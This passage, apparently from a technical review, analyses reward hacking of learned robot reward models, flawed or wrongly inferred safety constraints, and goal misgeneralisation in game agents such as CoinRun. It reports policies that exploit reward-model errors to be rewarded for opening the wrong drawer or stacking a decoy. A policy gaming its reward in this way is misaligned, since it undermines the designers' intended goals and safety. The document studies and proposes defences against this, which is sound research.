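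Even the rise in success is partly misleading. The eight Robometer runs added 10.0 points, but 5.1 of those came from rollouts in which the robot opened the middle drawer and also pulled the upper one out by more than 20 millimetres. With the completion reward, such rollouts accounted for 3.7 of the 14.5 points gained.

Liang and colleagues used the recipe in the third row for their own robot. Each step carries a penalty of 1 point minus the predicted progress, until Robometer's success estimate exceeds 0.6 and the attempt ends. Reaching that threshold early therefore avoids many penalties. In 4,464 drawer rollouts from a related experiment, 89% of wrong-object failures crossed the threshold, compared with 73% of successes. The wrong-object failures also crossed it sooner, on average at step 236 of 300, while successes crossed it at step 295.

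Luo and colleagues repeated the Robometer experiment with a different drawer layout and a second initial policy. This policy had already trained on learned rewards, including Robometer's, which may have affected the results. Success rose by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. The researchers also compared outcomes from the same starting conditions before and after training. Across five runs, 302 failures of other kinds became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures, while only 45 successes became wrong-object failures. Most of the new wrong-object failures therefore replaced attempts that had already failed, so they did not reduce the success rate.

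### The same policies on a physical arm

Luo and colleagues ran the initial policy and three policies trained with each main reward on a Franka Research 3 arm, using a full-size copy of the simulated cabinet. They did not train the policies any further. Each row of the table covers 120 trials, and the researchers switched between the three conditions in random order.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
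|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Each Robometer-trained policy pulled the wrong drawer in 9 to 11 of its 40 trials, compared with 3 to 5 for each completion-trained policy. The rate of wrong-object failures was 14.2 points higher after Robometer training, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. The rise in success is less certain, because its interval runs from about −2 to 16 points. The hardware trials are good evidence that the wrong-object failures transfer from simulation, but weaker evidence that success and wrong-object failures rise together on a physical robot. All the training took place in simulation, so the trials do not test reward hacking that arises during training on hardware.

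### Why the reward model looked accurate

The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure of how well a score separates two groups. Here it equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

On the initial policy's rollouts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 for successes against all failures. Against wrong-object failures alone it was 0.539, hardly better than tossing a coin. Only 72 of the 424 failures were wrong-object failures. The other 352 were easy to recognise, with an AUROC of 0.914, and they dominate the average:

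0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.850.

If every wrong-object failure had outscored every success, the overall figure would still have been about 0.76.

To find the cause of the confusion, Luo and colleagues kept the images of 3,584 rollouts and changed only the instruction. When the instruction was "pick up the cup", the average Robometer score of rollouts that had opened the middle drawer fell from 0.68 to 0.01. When it was "open the top drawer", those rollouts scored 0.75, and rollouts that had opened the upper drawer scored 0.60. The score therefore depended strongly on the kind of task but did not reflect which drawer the instruction named. RoboReward had the same problem.

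This happened even though Robometer's training included comparisons with videos of different tasks. Two tasks drawn from a collection of a million rollouts usually differ in more than the object, so a model can learn to reject most mismatches without learning which drawer "middle" refers to. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which a robot performs the same action on another object in the same scene. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) give similar advice in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods. They explain that a model that judges success can reject only the kinds of failure its negative examples cover, unless its design ties the judgement to the instruction in some other way.

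### Why optimisation increases both outcomes

The mathematical explanation uses the KL penalty, a common form of the penalty for moving away from a trusted policy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analysed it for language models, but the same argument applies to robot rollouts. If training maximises only the reward, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring behaviour. With the penalty, and with the initial policy π₀ as the trusted one, training maximises

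E_π[r] − β·KL(π, π₀), where KL(π, π₀) = E_π[log(π(τ)/π₀(τ))].

Here τ is a rollout, r(τ) is its reward, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two policies differ and is zero only if they are identical. A high β keeps the new policy close to the old one.

The best policy under this objective has an exact formula:

π*(τ) = π₀(τ)·exp(r(τ)/β) / Z.

Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the initial policy's rollouts, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is best, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(τ) = β·log(π*(τ)/π₀(τ)) + β·log Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

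β·log Z − β·KL(π, π*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*.

Optimisation therefore reweights the rollouts that the initial policy already produces. Suppose an outcome c, such as a wrong-object failure, makes up a share p₀(c) of them. Its new share is

p(c) = p₀(c)·M_c / Z,

where M_c is the average of exp(r/β) over the initial rollouts with that outcome. If β is large compared with the rewards, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and so

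p(c) / p₀(c) ≈ 1 + (mean reward of c − mean reward of all rollouts) / β.

Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its mean reward is above the overall mean, even if successes score higher. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived the same condition in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* to explain why language models trained on human preferences can become more likely to agree with users' false beliefs.

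On the initial drawer policy's rollouts, Robometer's mean reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for other failures. As an illustration, suppose β = 0.5 and every rollout scores exactly the mean for its outcome.

| Outcome | Mean reward | exp(r/β) | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.64 | 3.60 | 17% | 30% |
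| Wrong-object failure | 0.61 | 3.39 | 14% | 23% |
| Other failure | 0.18 | 1.43 | 69% | 47% |

Successes and wrong-object failures both become more common as low-scoring failures become rarer. With β = 0.1, the shares would be 61% successes, 37% wrong-object failures and 2% low-scoring failures. Successes would displace the wrong-object failures only at much lower values of β, because the gap between their scores, 0.64 and 0.61, is small.

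The effect depends on how poor the initial policy is. If 95% of rollouts were successes, 3% wrong-object failures and 2% other failures, the same arithmetic would give an overall mean of 0.63. Wrong-object failures, at 0.61, would then be below the mean and would become rarer.

In reality, scores vary within each outcome, and under strong optimisation the highest scores have the most influence. Suppose one wrong-object failure in ten scores 1 and the rest score 0, while every other rollout scores 0.2. The average wrong-object score is only 0.1, so weak optimisation makes these failures rarer. But under strong optimisation, with β = 0.1, the few that score 1 receive so much weight that wrong-object failures become far more common.

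Luo and colleagues saw the effect of strong optimisation in a simpler experiment. They took the policy that had already trained on learned rewards, left its network unchanged, and trained only the choice of which of 24 fixed sequences of random numbers it started from. Robometer gave this policy's wrong-object failures a higher average score than its successes. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 rollouts and successes fell from 12 to 4, so a developer watching the success rate would have noticed the change.

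The formula predicted the pattern of results in this simpler experiment well. Across 26 settings, which also included the stacking task and a second learned reward, the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89. The formula is only an approximation for training that changes the whole network, because PPO limits the size of each update instead of penalising the total distance from π₀, and because training can create behaviour that the initial policy never showed. Luo and colleagues reweighted the initial drawer rollouts until their mean reward had risen as much as it did in training. The reweighting predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures, while the eight Robometer runs produced increases of 10.0 and 10.2.

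Stopping training earlier does not solve the problem, because wrong-object failures rose along with success throughout training from the second initial policy. After 10 batches, success had risen by 1.1 points and wrong-object failures by 0.7; after 20, by 3.1 and 2.0; after 30, by 6.2 and 2.7; and after 40, by 8.4 and 3.8.

### Which rollouts compete with each other

The comparison with the overall mean works for the drawer because a wrong-object failure can replace any other rollout. The initial stacking policy, however, learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy, and it mostly chooses a cube by its position. If training makes it prefer the second position, it stacks whichever cube is there. A decoy stack then replaces a target stack, so the comparison for stacking should be between the scores of decoy stacks and target stacks.

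Robometer gave higher scores to stacks that used the cube from the second position, whichever cube that was. Luo and colleagues used this pattern to make a prediction for each of three placements before training.

| Placement | Mean reward, decoy stacks | Mean reward, target stacks | Will decoy stacks increase? | Decoy stacks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy second | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
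| Target second, near-red decoy first | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Target first, near-red or blue decoy second | 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were correct. Policies trained on true success in the same placements stopped stacking the decoy altogether, so Robometer's reward caused the increase to 69%.

The rule's prediction depended on the comparison group. In the second placement, the mean over all rollouts was only 0.34, so comparing decoy stacks with that mean would have predicted an increase. In the third placement, the policy chose between positions in much the same way for both decoy colours, so the very low scores for stacks with a blue decoy pushed it towards the target's position even when the decoy was nearly red. Applying the rule to each colour separately would have given the wrong prediction for the near-red decoy. Anyone using the rule therefore first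 has to find out which behaviours can replace each other.

### A check before training

Because the rule needs only the initial policy's rollouts, developers can apply it before they train anything:

1. Run the initial policy a few hundred times.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the reward model.
4. Compare the mean score of the wrong-object failures with that of the rollouts they compete with. If it is higher, training will probably make them more frequent.

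In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the check used between 120 and 512 rollouts, while one training run used 5,040. If there is no simulator, people can label the videos by hand. On videos of the initial policy's 120 physical trials, Robometer's average score was 0.59 for wrong-object failures, 0.34 for successes and 0.10 for all trials. The check would therefore have given a warning from real images too.

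The check predicted the direction correctly in all nine of the studies that fine-tuned the whole network, and seven of those predictions came before training. This is a good record, but the studies are closely related: they cover only two tasks and reward models from two research groups, with three to eight runs of each learned reward. All the policies are small and trained for a single task, so the check still needs testing on large VLAs. It also covers only failures that someone has thought to label.

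Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues found that more accurate reward models usually led to better policies, but they measured the policies by success, which also rose in the drawer task. According to Liang, Lin and colleagues, the accuracy a reward model needs depends on how hard its score will be optimised, so a score that is good enough to pick the best of several finished rollouts may not be good enough to train on.

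### Taking away the reward for the wrong object

If the check gives a warning, the developers need a different reward. Luo and colleagues first tried subtracting Robometer's score for "open the top drawer" from its score for the real instruction. This was worse at ranking successes above wrong-object failures, with an AUROC of only 0.19.

The successful repair changes the images instead. After each simulated rollout, the program takes the eight frames that Robometer will receive and returns every object that the instruction does not name to its starting position. The robot and the middle drawer stay where they were in each frame. The program then renders the frames again and passes them to Robometer. In a wrong-object failure, the new images show the upper drawer in its starting position, so the robot appears to have achieved nothing.

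On the initial drawer rollouts, this reduced the mean reward of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27. The mean reward of successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Training on the new reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same changes as training on true completion produced. Decoy stacks disappeared in the stacking placement where they had risen to 69%, and success there rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, the repaired policies had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of 120 trials and succeeded in 18.3%. These trials took place after the others, so a small change in conditions could have affected the comparison.

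Rendering the images a second time without moving anything did not help, which confirms that the benefit comes from resetting the objects. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved more than a millimetre, failed badly on the drawer task. The robot had nudged another drawer in 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes, and training with this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 of 512.

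The repair needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore the scene at each frame. A team that trains on a physical robot could instead train a classifier to recognise success. Luo and colleagues trained one in simulation with 384 labelled rollouts. Training the second initial policy on the classifier's output raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures.

Re-rendering also removes evidence of damage to objects that the instruction does not name. If the robot knocks over a glass on its way to the drawer, the new images show the glass still standing. The method stops rewarding the robot for pulling the upper drawer but does not penalise it for doing so. The share of all rollouts, successful or failed, in which the robot pulled that drawer out by more than 20 millimetres still rose by 4.7 percentage points after training on the repaired reward.

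## Constraints that are learned or priced wrongly

A designer who wants to forbid a behaviour, not just stop rewarding it, can write a constraint, such as a limit on contact force. A robot that respects the constraint may still cause the damage the designer wanted to prevent. The constraint may measure the wrong thing or limit only an average, or the robot may have inferred it wrongly from demonstrations.

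### Maximising reward within a budget

In a constrained decision problem, every step has a cost c as well as a reward r. Write J_r(π) and J_c(π) for a policy's expected total reward and expected total cost over a rollout. Training then looks for the policy that will

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where d is the budget. Many algorithms combine the two parts into one expression, the Lagrangian:

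J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d).

The multiplier λ, which is never negative, works as a price per unit of cost. For a fixed λ, the policy trains on the ordinary reward r − λc. The algorithm then adjusts the price, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the usual rule:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − d)).

The price rises when the policy exceeds the budget and falls when the policy stays below it. The step size η sets how quickly the price reacts.

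Suppose a robot arm can move fast, with 90% success and an expected cost of 0.5, or carefully, with 70% success and an expected cost of 0.05. A success earns 1 and the budget is 0.1. Fast movement scores higher when 0.9 − 0.5λ > 0.7 − 0.05λ, or when λ is below about 0.44. With η = 0.5 and λ starting at 0, three rounds of fast movement raise λ to 0.6. The robot then switches to careful movement, and λ falls by 0.025 per round until fast movement scores higher again. Training soon settles into a cycle of one fast round and eight careful ones, with an average cost of (0.5 + 8 × 0.05)/9 = 0.1.

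*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) reports such oscillations in deep reinforcement learning and changes the update rule to dampen them. But damping does not change which policy is best. In the example, the best policy within the budget still moves fast in one in nine rollouts, because this raises success from 70% to 72.2%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that policies may also break the constraint while λ is still adapting, so physical systems often need separate safeguards.

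### Hazards that cost nothing

Because λ multiplies the cost c, a hazard that adds nothing to c is not penalised, however high λ rises. For example, if c counts only gripper collisions, it stays at 0 when the arm's elbow knocks over a glass. If the safest path for the gripper takes the elbow through the glasses, the constraint makes this accident more likely.

Designers who cannot measure a hazard directly may use a prediction of it. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains VLAs inside a video world model that predicts the risk of collision. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) uses language models to help predict the cost from a written constraint, without needing the true cost.

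When a learned predictor estimates the constraint cost, training keeps the predicted cost within the budget, even if the true cost exceeds it. If the predictor misses collisions behind the gripper, training favours fast rollouts with these collisions, much as it exploits errors in a reward model.

One safeguard is to keep a measured cost in the constraint. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) does this and uses a vision-language model's danger score only as an extra term in the update of λ. A collision that the model misses still counts against the budget if the simulator or a sensor registers it.

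### Rare disasters within an average budget

A correct cost can still permit severe accidents, because J_c is an average. A policy meets a budget of 0.1 if one rollout in a hundred has a cost of 10, or if ten in a hundred have a cost of 1. If a cost of 1 is a scratch and a cost of 10 is a broken wrist, few people would consider the two policies equally safe. The first policy would also complete a test of 100 rollouts without a severe accident 37% of the time.

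The benchmark *CRAX* (2026) counts a policy as safe if its cost, averaged over 128 test episodes, stays below 25. A policy with 127 harmless episodes and one with a cost of 3,000 would pass, with an average of 23.4. Discounting can also hide accidents. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 10 at step 300 adds only about 0.5 to the discounted total.

The constraint can instead limit tail risk, commonly measured by the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst few per cent of rollouts. Suppose fast movement in the earlier example costs 10 in one rollout out of 20, careful movement costs 1 in one out of 20, and all other rollouts cost nothing. The policy that mixes them meets the average budget of 0.1, but its worst 1% of rollouts cost 6 on average. Limiting that average to 1 rules out fast movement entirely and lowers success from 72.2% to 70%. Success would fall further if the careful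 policy were worse at the task. Tail limits also need more data, since the worst 1% of 128 rollouts is about one rollout.

Another approach estimates where the robot can still avoid an accident. *ShieldVLA* (2026) trains a VLA to pursue reward inside that region and to recover when it comes near the edge. SafeVLA instead keeps a VLA's cumulative cost below a threshold, according to *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). Compared with SafeVLA, ShieldVLA reduced cumulative cost by 57% on average across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks and raised the success rate by 0.13. Safer behaviour therefore does not always reduce success, but an average reduction in cost does not show how severe the remaining accidents are.

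### Three explanations for a gentle grip

When a constraint is hard to write down, designers can try to infer it from people's behaviour. Suppose demonstrators pick up objects of up to 0.4 kg with a two-fingered gripper and never squeeze with more than 8 newtons. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, the grip force must at least equal the object's weight. The heaviest object weighs 3.9 newtons, so the demonstrators squeeze it up to about twice as hard as necessary. The robot then has to lift a 1.2 kg object, which weighs 11.8 newtons.

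| Why nobody exceeded 8 N | Constraint that fits | What the robot does with 1.2 kg |
|---|---|---|
| A harder grip would crush the objects | Never exceed 8 N | Cannot lift the object by gripping it |
| The objects were light | Do not exceed about twice the weight | Grips with up to about 24 N and lifts it |
| Habit, or a limit of the remote control | None | May grip as hard as its motor allows |

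All three explanations fit every demonstration. If the new object is a steel tin and the robot has inferred the 8-newton limit, it will fail to lift the tin. If the object is a thin glass jug and the robot has inferred no limit, it may crush the jug without breaking any constraint it has learned. These failures are the equivalent of goal misgeneralisation for constraints.

Habits and awkward controls shape real demonstrations. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) considers competent people whose control interface forces them into slow, indirect movements. A physical WidowX arm took 100 seconds to complete a pick-and-place task by imitation and 12 seconds with a method that looked for faster routes to the same goal. Treating the slow movements as a safety rule would have prevented that improvement.

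### Inferring a constraint from what people avoid

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the demonstrator pursues a known reward R while respecting an unknown set of constraints C. If C allows a rollout τ, its probability is

P(τ | C) = exp(R(τ)) / Z(C),

and otherwise it is 0. Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all the rollouts that C allows. Forbidding more rollouts makes Z(C) smaller, so the demonstrations become more probable as long as C still allows them. The method therefore looks for constraints that remove what the demonstrator would probably have done but did not do.

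For the gripper, suppose a gentle lift has a reward of 1 and a firm lift has a reward of 2, because a firm grip lets the arm move faster. Without a force limit, a demonstrator would lift gently with probability e/(e + e²) ≈ 0.27, so the probability of ten gentle lifts in a row would be about two in a million. With the limit, it would be 1, so ten gentle lifts are strong evidence for the limit. But if the reward penalises effort and a firm lift has a reward of −2, ten gentle lifts have a probability of 0.62 even without a limit, so they are very weak evidence for one. The inference therefore depends on knowing the demonstrator's reward for a firm lift.

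Even in the second case, the limit fits slightly better than no limit. The likelihood never falls when C forbids something that nobody demonstrated, so a method free to choose any constraint would forbid everything outside the demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one simple constraint at a time, always the one that removes the most probable undemonstrated behaviour, and stopping when the fit hardly improves. In a test with 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle, their method found the obstacle but also marked three squares of open floor as forbidden. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the method to actions with uncertain outcomes, where it also estimates how much risk the demonstrator tolerates.

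Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list of constraints with a neural network ζ(s, a), whose output is close to 1 for allowed actions and close to 0 for forbidden ones. Their algorithm repeats two steps:

1. It trains a policy to maximise the reward under the current constraint, using the Lagrangian.
2. It raises ζ on the demonstrations and lowers it on the policy's own rollouts, with a penalty for forbidding too much.

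Anwar and colleagues wanted a constraint that the robot never breaks, which means a budget of zero. No policy could meet that budget because the network's output never reaches exactly 1, so they used a very small average budget instead.

Researchers taught a simulated four-legged robot to stay out of an area behind it, then transferred the learned constraint to a simpler robot and to a four-legged one with two disabled legs. Both matched the demonstrator's performance. Two other methods produced no violations, but their robots earned less reward than robots trained without any constraint, because the learned constraints forbade too much. A robot can therefore have no violations even when its learned constraint is badly wrong.

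More varied demonstrations reduce this problem. Kim, Swamy and colleagues tested this in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023), using a simulated maze whose walls a robot could pass through for a penalty. A network trained on demonstrations of one route learned imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. When trained on demonstrations of all ten tasks, it approximately recovered the real walls. Identifying a constraint exactly is much harder. In the general case the paper analyses, it takes as many distinct demonstrator policies as there are state-action pairs.

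Even when the tasks vary, a constraint learned from one robot's demonstrations depends on how that robot moves. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) proved in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that, with ideal data and training, inference recovers the states from which the demonstrator could no longer avoid failure, rather than only the failures themselves. For example, a driver avoids a tree and also every position from which the car is moving too fast to miss it. A slow-turning car has more such positions than an agile one. They confirmed the pattern with a simulated car and about 200 pairs of start and goal positions. An agile robot trained with a constraint learned from a clumsy one therefore stays safe but avoids more than it needs to.

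### Violation rates in new settings

Some constraints concern the order of events, such as keeping a peg in contact with a hole while inserting it. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) searches for a logical formula that every demonstration satisfies and earlier policies break. In a simulated wiping task, the true rule required a contact force above 1.6 between two points. In the reported example, the method learned a threshold of 1.661, and rollouts that obeyed the learned formula never broke the true one.

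Results were worse on the peg task. The demonstrations used holes tilted by up to 10 degrees, and the tests used tilts of 45 and 90 degrees in either direction. Policies trained with the learned constraints broke the true one in 63.3% of test rollouts, though usually only slightly. A single bad step counts as a violation, and the Lagrangian lets a policy violate the learned constraint somewhat in exchange for more reward. In the example for this task, 11.2% of rollouts that fully satisfied the learned formula still broke the true constraint. Most violations therefore probably came from policies not fully obeying the learned constraint rather than from errors in it.

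The competing methods broke the true constraint in more than 85.9% of test rollouts on every task, except for one method that often got stuck at the start of the wiping task. They included the method from *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023), which was designed to carry constraints over to new objects. This method evaluates each step separately, so it cannot represent rules about the order of events.

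Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, learn constraints from safe demonstrations alone. Their method, CF-KKT, trains a model of how the robot moves and uses it to simulate small changes to the demonstrated actions. If a changed rollout would have received more reward, an optimal demonstrator must have had a reason to avoid it, so the method trains the constraint network to forbid the states along that rollout. Because this inference assumes the demonstrator is optimal, one who was merely slow out of habit would appear to be obeying a limit.

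Zhang and colleagues compared CF-KKT with an earlier method, ICSDICE, in four simulated mazes. Both methods received rollouts that might break the constraint. The table gives the share of time steps that broke the true constraint, along with the return, where values closer to zero are better.

| Maze | Violations: ICSDICE | CF-KKT | True constraint | Return: ICSDICE | CF-KKT | True constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
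| Obstacle | 17.4% | 4.2% | 1.8% | −45.8 | −55.6 | −58.2 |
| Wide | 20.0% | 8.5% | 3.2% | −63.4 | −68.5 | −70.2 |
| Disk | 14.0% | 8.0% | 0.0% | −47.1 | −48.3 | −48.5 |
| Zigzag | 20.9% | 9.3% | 6.0% | −56.4 | −62.4 | −68.3 |

Even a planner given the true constraint occasionally violated it, because the controller cut across corners. The planner also had the lowest return in every maze, so part of ICSDICE's higher return came from crossing forbidden areas.

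On five simulated walking and running tasks, CF-KKT reduced constraint violations by 34.6% to 96.8% compared with ICSDICE. The largest reduction was for a four-legged robot, whose violating steps fell from 87.5 to 2.8 per 1,000, while its return fell from 1,257 to 1,130. The return rose on two other tasks.

There is little evidence from physical robots. Cho and colleagues transferred their peg constraint to a Franka Panda arm, which inserted the peg into holes tilted at −25, 60 and 90 degrees after about four hours of further training for each. This shows that the transfer can work, but Cho and colleagues report no violation rate for the arm. The WidowX experiment measured time rather than safety, and all the violation rates given above come from simulation.

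### Caution or more demonstrations

A robot can also consider several possible constraints and act cautiously, as in inverse reward design. Suppose it gives the 8-newton limit a probability of 30% and obeys any limit with a probability above 5%. It will then never crush a jug that the limit would have protected, but it will also leave every 1.2 kg tin on the table. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) describes a less restrictive method, which learns a part that is guaranteed to belong to the true constraint. A robot that enforces only this part has more freedom to do the task, but it may enter dangerous states that the demonstrations did not reveal.

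New demonstrations can resolve the uncertainty without making the robot permanently overcautious. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) chooses start and goal conditions for further demonstrations that should reduce uncertainty about the constraint. For the gripper, one demonstration that lifts a heavy tin with 24 newtons rules out a universal 8-newton limit. It does not show whether a jug of the same weight can withstand that force, so someone also has to demonstrate handling fragile objects. This approach mainly requires more of people's time and more computation, rather than reducing task performance. In Kim and colleagues' method, for example, every additional task requires another constrained training run each time the constraint changes.

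## A correct reward and still the wrong goal

The gentle grips in the last example were consistent with three different constraints. A reward can likewise be consistent with more than one goal, even when it scores every training rollout exactly as the designers would. The policy may then learn an unintended goal that makes no difference until conditions change. Researchers have produced this failure deliberately in several games, and in at least one case came across it in a policy built for another purpose.

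### Two goals with the same score

Suppose every cabinet a robot trains on has a steel handle on the middle drawer and nowhere else. Reward R gives 1 for opening the middle drawer, and R′ gives 1 for opening the drawer with the steel handle. These are the same drawer in training, so R and R′ give every rollout the same score. Reinforcement learning uses a reward only through the scores it assigns. If the designers had written R′ by mistake and started from the same random numbers, training would have produced exactly the same network. The reward therefore cannot push the policy towards R rather than R′. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for two goals that look the same in training and differ elsewhere.

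A policy with the wrong goal can score well even when the match is imperfect. If one training cabinet in 100 has its steel handle on another drawer, a policy that always goes for steel still earns 99% of the available reward. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call one configuration of the environment a level and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. Let α be the share of training levels in which pursuing the wrong goal can reduce true reward. A policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere then has an average return at most α below the best possible. Training is never exact, so suppose it may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If α ≤ ε, it may stop at the policy with the wrong goal.

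The theorem shows only that this can happen. The policy that training finds depends on the learner's inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to learn some patterns more easily than others.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a single coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. A level ends when the character dies or takes the coin, or after 1,000 steps.

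*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), the first version of Langosco and colleagues' paper, describes a policy trained on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps. The researchers then tested it on new levels with the coin in a random but reachable place. The policy still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level. It sometimes hit the coin on the way, but often missed it and kept going.

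Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with the same amount of training and tested the policy on 50,000 levels. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, while an untrained program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected it in 55.50%. The 3.63-point difference may come from avoiding lava and monsters rather than from pursuing the coin. In one level they illustrate, the trained policy kept jumping against the end wall with the coin in view behind it.

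Shah and colleagues also checked this by training their own CoinRun policies with a different algorithm and making the coin invisible in some tests. The policies earned almost the same reward whether or not they could see the coin, so they were mostly running into it by accident.

A little variety in the coin's position during training reduces this failure. Koch and colleagues trained more policies with the coin placed randomly in up to 10% of levels, and the policies ignored it less often as that share rose. According to Abdel Sadek and colleagues, 2% was enough to prevent the failure. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position during training only within the last fifth of the level, and the resulting policies collected coins anywhere in the level. In this game, then, the training levels only had to separate the coin from the end wall, without covering every position where the coin might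 later appear.

For comparison, Langosco and colleagues also produce a capability failure in CoinRun by changing the contrast of the images that the policy receives.

### Keys, spheres and shields

In CoinRun the wrong goal earned full reward throughout training, but Koch and colleagues also built a game, Keys and Chests, where it did not. The policy moves through a maze, picks up keys and uses one key to open each chest, and only opening a chest earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and it made sense to collect every one. In the test mazes, which had twice as many keys as chests, the policy went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the delay reduced its discounted return. Occasionally it spent the rest of the rollout trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at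 the corner of the screen.

A policy that needs keys to open chests correctly learns from its training mazes that keys are useful, but it also pursues them beyond the point where they help. A household robot trained in homes where clean cloths were always scarce could likewise keep collecting them in a home with a full cupboard.

Shah and colleagues give one example that was not designed as a demonstration. In a three-dimensional simulated world, a policy has to visit five coloured spheres in an order that changes from one rollout to the next. It gains reward for visiting the correct next sphere and loses reward for visiting a wrong one. In training, a second character often visited the spheres in the correct order and sometimes disappeared partway through. Although the policy received no reward for following itself, it learned to follow this partner and to remember the order after the partner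 had gone.

Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with one that always chose a wrong sphere. The policy followed it around the obstacles, collecting repeated penalties, and scored far worse than random movement. Its input included its recent reward, so it had the information it needed to stop following the partner and look for the right order itself. When the researchers instead turned the policy's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This was a capability failure, and it lost much less reward.

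A policy's own success can also create conditions that were absent or rare in training. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, apples earn reward, monsters take it away, and a shield destroys the first monster that touches its carrier. One policy trained on 25-step rollouts, in which monsters were nearly always present and shields were useful. In 200-step rollouts, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. A policy trained on 100-step rollouts, which included time without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step rollouts.

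All these policies control characters in games and simulated worlds. None controls a robot, physical or simulated, and none has to deal with contact forces or noisy sensors. These examples show that the failure can occur under a correct reward, but not how often it occurs in robots.

### What the learner's biases favour

Koch and colleagues expect a policy to be more likely to learn the wrong goal when that goal is simpler than the right one, when it gives feedback at many steps while the true reward is rare, or when the true reward is hard to predict except by way of the wrong goal. In the last case, they expect larger networks to do better because they have more capacity to model the true reward. They suspected that the policy in CoinRun learned to move right because that is such a simple rule for choosing actions.

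They also built a maze in which no such rule was available. The policy was trained to reach a yellow gem at random positions, then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It occasionally got stuck in a corner but otherwise always went for the star, so colour mattered more than shape.

Brown and Young (2026) found the opposite in a much larger study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 policies in small mazes to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring, some in one stage and some in two stages with different objects. They then tested each policy on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, which included a colour and two shapes that no policy had trained on. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and the policies were most strongly drawn to crosses. The two studies used different images and networks, so it is safest to treat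 a preference for colour or shape as specific to the learner and setting.

The policies mostly had orderly preferences between unfamiliar objects, although nothing in the training required this. For each policy, Brown and Young gave every object a score and predicted choices from the scores with the same formula that reward models use for human choices. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the object pairs correctly predicted which object the policy would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

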